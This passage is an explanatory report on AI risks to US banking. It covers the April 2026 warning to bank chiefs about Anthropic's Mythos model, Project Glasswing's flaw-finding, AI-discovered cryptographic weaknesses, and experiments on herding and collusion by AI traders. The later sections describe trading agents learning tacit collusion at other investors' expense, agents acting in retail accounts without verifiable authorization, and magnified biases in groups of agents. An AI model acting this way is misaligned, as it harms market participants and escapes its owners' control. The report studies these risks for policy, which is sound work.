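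The automatic approval is probably the bill's weakest provision, and Congress could change it without giving up the sandbox. It protects firms from the real risk that an agency will delay their applications indefinitely. Congress could instead set a deadline after which the agency must explain the delay in writing or the firm can go to court. Either option would offer some of the same protection without letting weak proposals through.

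A sandbox could also favor some firms over others. A large bank can write a business plan and an economic estimate more easily than a community bank, and a firm that gets in may operate under lighter rules than its competitors for a year or more. The agencies would report to Congress on the results each year, starting within two years of enactment, but only in aggregate and without naming the firms. Competitors might learn from the reports which kinds of projects worked, but not who had received a waiver or whether a rival's advantage came from a better product.

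The most serious limitation for financial stability is that a sandbox has to be small to be safe. A test at one bank can measure how often a fraud tool makes mistakes, but not what happens when a thousand banks use that tool and criminals discover a kind of transfer it always lets through. Similarly, a one-year trial of a credit model won't show how it performs in a recession unless one occurs that year. Regulators could learn more about these dangers by collecting data on which banks use which vendors, and by simulating the failure of a widely used model at every bank that uses it on the same day.

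## The April 2026 warning to bank chiefs about Anthropic's Mythos model

In February, Bessent told Congress that state and non-state actors could use AI against banks, but he did not name any AI system. On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release widely because of how well it could find and exploit flaws in software. The same day, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks at the Treasury to warn them about the model.

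### The announcement and the meeting

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Its ability to break into software came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for that purpose, according to *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. These were "zero-day" flaws, which the software's developers did not know about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in widely used video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

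Developers had already repaired the flaws that Anthropic described in the announcement, but by mid-April they had repaired less than 1 percent of the total, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. Anthropic said it would not make the model generally available, and that a wide release of similar models would have to wait for safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. In the meantime it gave defenders access through Project Glasswing. The eleven outside partners at the launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, the only bank among them. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

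Bloomberg first reported the meeting at the Treasury two days after it took place. Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, confirmed it on Fox News. He said the bankers were already in town that day, and that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with them, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026) also confirmed the meeting and its subject.

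Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people, that the officials summoned Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the only bank with announced access to Mythos, could not attend.

Unnamed sources also said the officials wanted to make sure that banks knew about Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems. Some said Powell's presence showed that the concern was systemic risk and was unrelated to the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. The Federal Reserve and the banks declined to comment, and the Treasury did not respond.

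Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out", which suggests the government had a say in the timing. But Anthropic presented the decision as its own and made a wider release depend on better safeguards. Both accounts may be partly right, since Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials, but they leave it unclear who could have ended the delay.

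### Why faster discovery of flaws matters to banks

Serious software flaws are common, but for a long time few people had the skill to find and use them, which gave everyone some protection. Anthropic argued that AI had sharply reduced the cost and skill required. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, engineers with no formal security training could ask Mythos to look for flaws in the evening and have working results the next morning.

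Bloomberg noted that none of Anthropic's examples related specifically to financial institutions. This is only mildly reassuring, because banks use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. Shared software also means that one flaw can disrupt many banks at once. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1 percent chance of a serious outage in a given month. If the outages are independent, the chance that ten or more banks fail in the same month is less than one in ten million. If the only cause is a flaw in software they all use, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail at once. Both cases average one bank outage a month, but only the second threatens the financial system.

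Many small banks also depend on a core provider that they cannot replace quickly. If the provider has to shut down to deal with an attack, the banks have to wait until it is running again.

Repairs are slow even after a vendor issues a patch. Sullivan & Cromwell explained that a bank needs a complete inventory of its devices and programs, enough trained people to test the patch, and a way to check that every machine has received it. Testing takes time, but skipping it is dangerous because a faulty update can stop payments. Finding flaws faster does not make anyone safer until repairs catch up. If developers learn of 1,000 flaws a month and can repair only 200, they will have a backlog of 4,800 after six months.

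Payments are the most concentrated part of the system. In the Atlanta Fed's *Policy Session Two* (2026), a conference speaker described bank payments as a closed hub-and-spoke network, with banks on the spokes and the Federal Reserve and other market infrastructure at the hub. The Federal Reserve owns and operates several payment systems itself. According to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, it provides wire transfers (through Fedwire), batch payments and instant payments to thousands of institutions.

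Forty-two very large banks use CHIPS, a private network for large transfers. But CHIPS relies on Fedwire for its funding, so it is not a fully independent backup. A long Fedwire failure could start the same chain of delayed payments and hurried bond sales that an outage at one large bank might cause, but it would start at thousands of banks at once.

Bankers were worried about this danger. In June, Mueller reported that warnings about threats to the payment systems had helped prompt Bessent's concern about AI. The warnings were about a possible outage, and Mueller did not report that one had occurred.

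### The Council's cyber chapter

FSOC had discussed cyber risk in Section 3.2 of its 2025 annual report, published four months before the meeting. It correctly predicted that AI would make attacks more sophisticated, easier to carry out on a large scale and harder to detect, and that generative AI would let less skilled people attack banks.

Most of FSOC's examples involve deceiving people. Criminals could imitate a trusted person's voice or face, write personalized phishing messages, set up fake investment websites or use chatbots to lure victims. FSOC mentioned that they could also use AI to write malicious code, but it did not discuss that a model could find thousands of unknown flaws in software that nearly everyone uses, or how fast firms can repair such flaws. For defense, it expected AI to spot suspicious activity and contain an attack. It did not suggest that banks use AI to find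 their own flaws first, which is the main idea of Project Glasswing.

This gap is partly excusable, because the Council could not have known in December 2025 about Mythos, which Anthropic called a leap in ability. But Anthropic also wrote that models had steadily improved at reading code and spotting flaws over the preceding year, so there were signs to notice.

The passages on outside providers have held up better. FSOC warned that an incident at one important provider could affect many firms, especially if it had few substitutes. It also noted that cyber insurance generally covers an incident at a single organization but not a catastrophe with systemic effects. A bank's policy therefore might not pay out in the event that worried Bessent and Powell.

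FSOC recommended the information sharing, joint monitoring and exercises that Bessent later listed for Congress. It also recommended closer coordination among the regulators that examine outside providers, and it wanted agencies to use AI for defense. A tabletop exercise can cover whether a firm should disconnect from another after an attack, and when it should reconnect. If a bank suspects that hackers are inside a payments company, cutting the connection protects the bank but delays its customers' money. If 50 banks do this at once, they may cause the outage they fear. Officials and bankers can work out beforehand who should make the decision and what information it would require.

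These exercises prepare people for the hours after an attack but do not help a bank repair its software sooner. FSOC said recent exercises had shown the importance of clear governance and early communication with the public. The officials who called the April meeting did not follow the lesson about communication, since the public learned of the meeting from unnamed sources.

FSOC's last recommendation on cyber risk was to begin moving to quantum-resistant encryption. It estimated that quantum computers able to break current encryption could appear in five to ten years, and that the move might take five to fifteen. Banks that started immediately could therefore still finish five years or more too late. FSOC added that attackers were probably already stealing encrypted data to read later. It was right to urge an early start, but it expected the threat to come from quantum computers and did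 not consider that AI might find weaknesses in the encryption's mathematics first.

### Project Glasswing and the repairs

By early June, the roughly 50 initial partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then offered access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. They included power, water, health and communications companies, and many vendors whose code other organizations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

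The figure of 10,000 counts all the flaws found, whether or not they have been repaired. In the same post, Anthropic called verifying, disclosing and patching flaws the new bottleneck, and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Its original funding was mostly credits for using Mythos, up to $100 million, compared with $4 million in donations to open-source organizations, which support the people who maintain much of the world's shared software. Partners can also use the credits to have Mythos write patches, but a person usually still has to check that a patch works.

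Little is public about what the banks repaired. In her May speech, Governor Cook cited a May 12 Reuters report headlined "Anthropic's Mythos Sends U.S. Banks Rushing to Plug Cyber Holes". The headline is good evidence that banks responded, but it doesn't show how many holes there were or whether smaller banks were keeping up. Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to patch faster, check their vendors, limit how far an intruder could move between systems, and improve detection, though the firm acknowledged that none of this was new.

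The restrictions on Mythos could give defenders only a temporary head start. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that forecast, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. In late August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). On October 6, Anthropic replaced the closed partnership with a broader program in which qualifying security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models.

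### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

Banks use encryption to keep payment instructions secret in transit, and digital signatures to check who sent them. If a widely used signature method failed, a bank might be unable to tell a real instruction from a forgery. Such a weakness is also harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw, because a bank can patch a program by itself but can change how it signs payment messages only if the banks and networks that receive them change too.

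In July, *Trump moves up federal quantum-encryption deadlines* (Pape, 2026) reported that two executive orders had brought the federal deadlines for that change forward to 2030, after new research made today's codes easier to break. Later that month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

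US banks that operate abroad may face earlier or stricter demands than Washington's. Meghji (2026), in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?*, argued in September that their hardest deadline came from foreign supervisors and SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks in different countries. Meghji proposed four remedies and thought three of them needed no new legal powers.

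On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners and operators of national security systems to speed up the switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately, because of recent advances in mathematics and cryptography. The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight technology companies supported the faster switch. The Bank of England also told lenders that day to switch as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026).

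On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI explained the source of the warning. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain codes that keep internet traffic secure. The mathematics behind those codes is itself at fault, so the weaknesses have always existed. The companies had reported them to the government and restricted access to the findings, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

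They gave assurances that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards. The second assurance matters more for planning, because banks might otherwise spend years moving to codes that were also weak. Anthropic had reported a theoretical attack on codes of the new type only days earlier. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. The companies stressed that the two findings were unrelated.

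Outsiders cannot check the first assurance while the details are secret, but the companies are not its only source. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agreed that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*, another Reuters reprint. Banks may still have less than a decade to prepare. The people who know most about the weaknesses gave themselves less than seven months to change their own systems.

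| Who is moving to post-quantum cryptography | Target date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| US federal government | 2030 |
| Britain, highest-priority services | 2031 |
| Britain, complete migration | 2035 |

The first row is not a direct guide to a bank's own deadline, because Anthropic and OpenAI are young companies with modern systems, while a large bank may have to find old codes in thousands of programs, cash machines and vendor contracts. But a bank that has not yet listed where it uses the old codes is clearly late. The Swiss regulator said on December 3 that a survey of financial institutions had found that action plans and concrete strategies were missing.

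The same day, Martin Moloney, a senior official at the Financial Stability Board, said it was "not obvious or clear" how regulators would develop the tools to protect banks from such rapid change. He doubted that more capital was necessarily the answer. Bloomberg had noted in April that regulators already require banks to hold some capital against cyberattacks and other operational risks. Banks can use that capital to absorb a loss, but they would need other means to restart a payment system or replace a broken code.

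### Evidence of harm in 2026

No regulator or bank seems to have published a figure for a financial firm's losses from an AI-assisted attack in 2026. When Fox's Maria Bartiromo asked Bessent whether Americans needed to worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts, he answered, "You should," according to PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks*. The article mentions no victims. In December an unnamed US official told Caputo and colleagues that "bank accounts are not being drained."

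The available figures don't measure losses from AI-enabled attacks. Sullivan & Cromwell cites a finding by CrowdStrike, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, that they rose 89 percent in 2025. That figure predates Mythos and counts attacks rather than losses. FSOC reported $13.7 billion in losses from cyber-enabled fraud in a single year and North Korea's theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange ByBit in 2025, but it did not estimate how much of either was due to AI.

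The lack of a figure is only weak evidence that AI has done no harm. A stolen password or an exploited flaw may look the same whether or not the attacker used AI, so a bank might record an AI-assisted theft as ordinary fraud. Banks also have reasons to keep quiet about successful attacks. But a disaster on the scale that Bessent and Powell feared would be much harder to hide, and the US financial system does not appear to have had one.

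The clearest financial effect so far came from the warnings. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged in early December and shares in cybersecurity companies soared, as investors tried to work out what the discoveries meant. Caputo and colleagues described the government's and the companies' seemingly mixed messages as chaotic, and reported that even security experts had struggled to judge how serious the threat was. This is another reason to take FSOC's point about early public communication seriously, because a bank can lose deposits if customers believe its systems are unsafe, even if they are wrong.

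### Stronger banks or more exposed ones

Cook, who chairs the Federal Reserve Board's committee on financial stability, said in May that the ultimate implications of AI for cybersecurity were unclear. She acknowledged that tools such as Mythos had found flaws that no one could detect before. But programmers can use the same tools to secure important systems, and she thought AI might make financial institutions more resilient.

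A good argument supports her view. The OpenBSD flaw existed for 27 years, and anyone who found it could have exploited it. Now that developers have fixed it, no future model can exploit it in an updated system. If defenders fix old flaws faster than attackers can use them, banks will have more secure software than they had before Mythos.

Cook also warned that AI could undo this progress by making code easier to write, because the extra code may strain the people and processes that review it for security. If a bank produces three times as much code but has the same number of reviewers, each line gets a third of the attention. AI can help with the reviews, but the bank then depends on it both to write the code and to find the mistakes. Cook's optimism therefore seems more justified for old, widely shared software than for the new programs that banks are writing in a hurry.

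Her hope also depends on which banks get help. Bessent and Powell warned a few of the largest, and JPMorgan had early access to Mythos, while thousands of smaller banks got neither the warning nor access. Missing the meeting may have done the smaller banks little harm, because Anthropic published its main findings the same day. Not having Mythos hurt them more. But most of them run software written by other companies, so they probably benefit more when a core provider gets access than they would from using the model themselves. Anthropic's decision in June to admit many vendors was therefore good for small banks, if the vendors fix their software and the banks install the fixes.

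Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, objects to how the officials held the meeting. In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Shah argues that the bank chiefs left with important information from two of the country's most senior financial officials but no indication of what the law now expected of them. If hackers broke into one of the five banks next year and its shareholders sued the directors for ignoring a warning, a court might have to decide what Bessent and Powell said without any official account of it. Shah sees similar uncertainty about what banks must disclose to investors and whether regulators would consider their security reasonable.

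Shah wants the Treasury and the banking agencies to issue guidance for future such meetings. The guidance would specify the conditions for calling one and who must attend. After each meeting, officials would send the firms a confidential written summary, and each firm would have to pass it to its board's risk committee and document its response.

The summary is the best part of this proposal. It would take little effort, and officials could write it afterward so that it didn't delay an urgent warning. The banks' lawyers are already writing their own versions of what happened, though agencies may fear that an official record would bind them later or end up in court. Agencies could also be somewhat open about such meetings. When Canadian officials and bank executives met about cybersecurity that same week, the finance ministry confirmed the meeting and said that Anthropic's model had come up.

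Shah's guidance would do less for small banks because only systemically important banks, other Council-designated firms, and major energy and health organizations would have to attend. A community bank would still hear nothing unless officials also sent state supervisors and smaller institutions a version of the summary without the sensitive details.

Elizabeth Warren was more concerned about the government's capacity to help. In a June 3 letter to Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she warned that models such as Mythos could expose the financial system to destabilizing attacks, and she called for stronger bank supervision and better threat detection. In the committee's press release (2026), she also said that the administration had cut the workforce of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, by almost a third in 2025. Community banks rely on the agency's free warnings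 and advice much more than JPMorgan does, because JPMorgan can hire its own security researchers.

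## AI in trading: experiments on herding and collusion

A trading model that many financial firms use can harm them all at once, as a cyberattack can, but without an attacker. If many firms let similar models decide what to buy and sell, they may all sell the same bonds at the same time, and the falling price will hurt even firms that never used AI. The models may also learn to trade in ways that keep prices favorable to their owners, without being told to and without communicating. The Council's 2025 report mentions automated trading only as a useful application of AI.

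### The warnings from Barr and Cook

Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve described both dangers in a speech in Milan on November 16, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that traders might react alike to news if they all rely on a few models with similar training data. A flaw shared by those models, or manipulated data, could then disrupt markets more widely. He also warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilize markets, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). A year earlier, Barr had said that trading algorithms designed to maximize profit might arrive at "tacit collusion", in which rivals keep prices in their favor without agreeing to do so.

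These warnings are mostly about the future, since Barr added that firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading. People in the markets also seem to worry more about other AI risks than about herding. In the Federal Reserve's survey for its November report on financial stability, 87 percent of contacts called AI a salient risk. Reuters lists cyberattacks, complex financing and a possible slowdown in AI earnings as the reasons, to which Barr added herding.

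He also applied the argument to bank deposits. An AI agent that manages a customer's money might notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or a sign that the bank is in trouble, and move the money at once. The bank runs of 2023 were already very fast, and agents could leave banks and regulators even less time to respond. Barr said major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorization, so a bank in a run might also have to work out which withdrawals its customers wanted.

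In her May speech, Cook said that traditional trading algorithms follow simple rules, fixed in advance by a programmer, at enormous speed. Newer systems, she said, learn from experience, adapt to current conditions and analyze text such as news. She listed "more correlated trading" and "endogenous model collusion" among the risks that policymakers and academics had noted. Researchers have mostly studied these two risks separately and with different kinds of AI.

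### A worked example of herding

Herding means traders copy one another instead of acting on their own information. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee, reports the main experiment on whether AI traders herd. A simplified version of the experiment's market shows why anyone would herd.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, so its expected value is 50 without further information. Each trader receives a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70 percent of the time. The traders act in turn, and each sees what earlier traders did.

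The first two traders receive good signals and buy. The third receives a bad signal, but she can infer from the two purchases that the others had good ones. Each good signal multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 7/3 (0.7 divided by 0.3), and each bad signal multiplies them by 3/7. Two good signals and one bad one leave odds of 7 to 3, or a probability of 70 percent, so she values the asset at 70.

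If the price is fixed at 50, she expects to gain 20 by buying, so she ignores her own signal and copies the others. She would also have bought with a good signal, so the fourth trader learns nothing from her purchase. He is in the same position she was, so he and everyone after him also buy. Economists call this an information cascade. When the first two signals are good, there is still a 16 percent chance that the asset is worthless. In that case everyone still buys it, although most of the later traders have bad signals.

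Now suppose a market maker, a dealer who quotes the price and trades with everyone, also draws the right conclusion from the first two purchases. The odds are then 49 to 9, so the dealer raises the price to about 84.5. The third trader still values the asset at 70, so she sells, with an expected gain of 14.5. With a good signal, she would have valued it at 93 and bought. Her trade therefore reveals her signal, and the dealer uses it to set the next price, so the market can correct an early mistake.

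Real dealers are usually less sure what a purchase means, because the buyer may know nothing. In one version of the experiment, the market maker believes any given trade has only a 14 percent chance of coming from someone with a signal. Under the formulas in Hansen and Lee's March 2026 draft, two purchases then raise the price to only 58. The third trader knows the earlier buyers were probably informed, so she values the asset at about 69 and buys.

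| How the price responds to trades | Price after two purchases | Third trader's value, bad signal | Third trader's value, good signal | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 | 70 | 93 | Buys in either case |
| Slowly | 58 | 69 | 92 | Buys in either case |
| Fully | 84.5 | 70 | 93 | Follows her signal |

The third trader earns more on average by copying the others, which economists call optimal herding. In suboptimal herding, traders follow the crowd even though it lowers their expected profit. Hansen and Lee give the example of the small investors who drove up the share price of the retailer GameStop in 2021. The distinction matters less to the financial system than to the trader. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that both kinds make the worst losses larger.

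### The experiment by Hansen and Lee

Hansen and Lee copied a 2009 experiment by the economists Cipriani and Guarino, who recruited 32 people from financial institutions in London and divided them into four groups of eight. After two practice rounds, each group played eight rounds in which the price responded fully to trades and eight in which it responded slowly.

In the new version, AI agents replaced the professionals. They ran on four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 70B from Meta, and Nova Pro from Amazon. Each model played four sessions of eight trading rounds under each price rule. In every round, the agents saw the current price, the trades so far, and their own earlier decisions and reasons. Each agent then gave two decisions to buy, sell or do nothing, one for a good signal and one for a bad signal. A computer chose one agent to trade,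 and the price changed accordingly.

Asking for both answers shows directly whether the signal affects the agent's decision. With eight agents in a session, the design produces about 256 decisions for each model under each rule. But agents on the same model saw the same prices and trades, so their decisions are far from independent and provide weaker evidence than 256 independent decisions would.

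The results below are percentages of all decisions, with the four models averaged.

| Decision | People, full price response | AI, full price response | People, slow price response | AI, slow price response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows either signal | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Follows one signal, does nothing on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Makes the same trade on either signal | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
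| Does nothing on either signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Trades against both signals | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The AI agents never herded under either rule. When they made the same trade whichever signal they received, they always traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals herded in roughly 5 or 6 percent of their decisions. In a third version, with the price fixed at 50, the agents followed their own signals more than 99 percent of the time.

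The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. When the price responded fully, Llama 3 followed its signals in 98 percent of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71 percent, but Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so in only 37 and 38 percent, below the rate for professionals. These two models often followed one signal and did not trade on the other, which is a milder failure than trading against the evidence.

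Cook cited the study as evidence that AI agents "make more rational decisions than humans". She said it suggested that they rely on data and analysis instead of simply following market trends, which could mean fewer price bubbles. She reported the study's conclusion fairly, but in this experiment "rational" means only that a trader follows its own signal. The agents often did so because they overlooked the other evidence they had.

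In one round with a slow price, for example, there had been four purchases and one sale, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, as if no one had traded yet. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought with either signal. With a bad signal, it would have sold an asset worth 83 for 62. Herding would have been profitable in 37 percent of the agents' decisions under this rule, but they never herded. The professionals also missed most of their opportunities to do so.

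The same oversight explains the trades against the crowd. In one session, several sales had reduced the price to about 15.5. An agent with a bad signal still estimated the asset's value at 30, so it chose to buy, although the evidence implied a value of about 7. Such a buyer steadies a falling market only by mistake and would lose money on average. A firm that noticed the losses would fix the model or stop using it.

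### When the AI traders herded

Because a bank or fund would probably adapt a model to make money before trading with it, Hansen and Lee also ran a version of the experiment in which the prompt told the agents when herding was optimal. With the slow price, the agents then followed the crowd in 47 percent of their decisions and their own signals in only 19 percent. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to about 15 per decision. They still herded less often than was profitable, since herding would have made money in 82 percent of decisions.

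This result is more relevant to financial stability than the headline result, because a trading firm would want the extra profit. It also suggests that better models could herd more. The agents avoided herding partly because they did not think through what earlier trades revealed, and a more capable model may do that without being told to. The March 2026 draft still reports results for the same four models, which are now far behind the best available.

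It is less clear whether more optimal herding would be bad for markets. It can bring information into prices faster, and customers who leave a bank that really is insolvent impose a useful discipline on other banks. But Hansen and Lee note that optimal herding can also push prices too far, concentrate selling, and set off suboptimal herding in other markets.

The agents also herded when the experimenters changed the colors of the signals, which were originally white and blue. The agents followed their signals 99 percent of the time when green meant good and red meant bad, but 51 percent of the time when those meanings were reversed. With the meanings reversed, they herded in 9 percent of decisions and traded in the wrong direction on both signals in 25 percent. The 25 percent is an average across four models, so it could come from a single model that got every trade backwards.

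No trading desk would label its signals this way, but real news can be just as counterintuitive. A bad jobs report often raises the price of government bonds because investors expect lower interest rates. A model that associates "bad" with "sell" could make the wrong trade, and every firm using that model could make it at the same time.

Other changes had less effect on herding. The agents herded in only 0.4 percent of decisions when told that each unit of profit was worth a million pounds, and in 0.3 percent when the experiment ran for ten sessions instead of four. The agents' assigned roles affected how often they used their signals. When the price responded fully, agents told to act like a human followed their signals 90 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those told to act like an automated financial adviser.

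### Shared signals and shared mistakes

In the experiment, each trader's signal is independent of the others', so when traders follow their own signals, their errors tend to cancel out and the market benefits. In slides discussing the study at a Dallas Fed conference, Haoyang Liu asked what would count as private information for an AI agent in the real world, since almost everything available to it is public.

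This is a serious objection. If ten traders have independent signals that are each wrong 30 percent of the time, the chance that all ten are wrong together is about six in a million. If all ten use the same model to read the same news, they effectively have one signal, and the chance is 30 percent. Hansen and Lee's test would find no herding because none of the traders is copying another, but the price would move as if they were copying each other.

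Hansen and Lee's data contain a small example. In one round with a price of 30, every agent running Claude 3.5 declined to trade on one of its signals. The agents didn't need to copy each other, because they shared a model and so made the same calculation. Hansen and Lee describe dependence on similar models as a separate concern and leave it for other research.

*Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* tests the problem more directly, with AI trading agents that look up documents before they trade. The experimenters control what fraction of the documents the agents have in common. The agents see identical market data, follow the same cautious risk limits and cannot communicate, so only the shared documents can link their behavior, and the study finds that they lead to herding. This setup is closer to how a firm would use a language model than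 a market with colored signals. The result also suggests that firms using different models could still trade alike if they subscribed to the same few sources of news and data.

Using different models might still keep firms from all selling at once. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested language models in a well-known laboratory market with six traders and fifty periods, and found that behavior varied widely from model to model. But this variety could shrink as models improve. The same paper cites research by Chen and colleagues in which newer reasoning models traded according to an asset's fundamental value, meaning what its future income is worth.

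Trading on fundamental value is usually good for stability. In Henning, Ojha, Spoon and colleagues (2025), *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, AI agents kept prices near the fundamental value in a type of market where people tend to create bubbles. However, the experimenters told the agents what dividends and interest rates to expect, so the agents could calculate that value. Investors in a new technology company don't get that information. If most models overestimate the company's future earnings in the same way, they could all pay too much for its shares even though each is trading on its estimate of fundamental value.

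A model that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction among language models could magnify their biases, create new ones or reverse their preferences. The effects did not grow steadily with the size of the group, so a test with a few agents may not predict how thousands would behave in a market.

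This matters in a run, when each investor's best decision depends on what the others do. *Ex Machina* studies language models acting as investors who must decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. If the fund's assets are very good or very bad, the decision is easy. In between, theory allows either everyone to stay or everyone to leave. In that middle range, the models' decisions became highly unpredictable because they formed different beliefs about what the others would do. The decisions became more consistent when each model received a slightly different private signal about the assets. Although these investors did not herd, a fund manager who cannot tell whether customers will stay may have to hold far more cash or sell assets early.

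### AI traders that learn to collude

Collusion differs from herding because the traders benefit from it at other investors' expense. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which AI speculators know more than other investors about what an asset is worth. The speculators learned to earn more than they could have under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

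These speculators use reinforcement learning rather than language models. Each program tries different actions, records the profits and gradually favors the most profitable ones. Hao Yang (2025), discussing the paper in workshop slides of the same title, describes the method as Q-learning in a trading game that repeats indefinitely. For each situation, the program estimates the value of every action by adding the profit it expects now to the discounted profit it expects later. Because it counts later profits, it can learn that holding back now sometimes earns more over time.

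The traders gain by holding back. Suppose, for example, that two traders know a stock priced at $50 is worth $60, and that every thousand shares they buy between them raises the price by $1.

| What the two traders do | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back and buy 2,500 shares | $55.00 | $12,500 |
| One buys 3,750, the other 2,500 | $56.25 | About $14,060 and $9,375 |
| Both compete and buy 3,333 | $56.67 | About $11,110 |

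Both traders are better off if both hold back, but each could earn more by cheating while the other holds back. Without an agreement, something has to stop them from cheating.

Dou and colleagues found two ways this can happen. In the first, the programs learn a price-trigger strategy. Each program holds back as long as the price behaves as expected. If the price jumps too far, the program treats the jump as a sign of cheating and trades aggressively for a while. In the example, a program that cheats gains about $1,560 once and then loses about $1,390 in each round of aggressive trading, so two rounds make cheating unprofitable. According to the paper, this works when random trading is limited and enough investors trade without paying much attention to information. With a lot of random trading, a program could not distinguish a jump caused by a rival from one caused by a large random order.

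The second mechanism doesn't depend on punishment. A program tries aggressive trading, loses money a few times through bad luck, and gives it up before learning that it is profitable on average, which the paper calls "over-pruning". If every program learns in the same way, they all give up aggressive trading. Fair Observer describes the cause as "homogenized learning biases". The programs profit because they all make the same mistake, so the use of similar algorithms is a problem here too.

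Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which he counted, with its variants, 322 times in the paper's 44 pages. He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, and that the paper itself rules out any agreement or intent. He has a point about the word, and a court might well agree. But other investors get the same bad prices whether or not the traders agreed on anything. If the law forbids only agreements, regulators may have no case against the owners of the programs.

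A stronger practical reason for doubt is that these programs learn slowly. Q-learning agents may need millions of interactions to settle into a strategy, and a real market can change completely in that time. Language models could remove this obstacle because they have already learned a great deal about business strategy in training. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, pricing agents built on language models quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid starting a price war. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected the prices.

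Those agents set prices for sellers in a market with few competitors, and auction experiments in the same paper gave similar results. On a stock exchange, by contrast, thousands of traders can compete away an unusual profit. Collusion seems more likely in a thinly traded bond, where a few dealers trade with each other every day, than in the shares of a large company.

The collusion studies are consistent with Hansen and Lee's experiment, in which agents paid too little attention to other traders over eight rounds. Dou and colleagues' programs had a very long time to learn how their rivals' behavior affected their own profits. A trading firm could give a language model similarly long experience in the market, but neither experiment shows how such a trader would behave.

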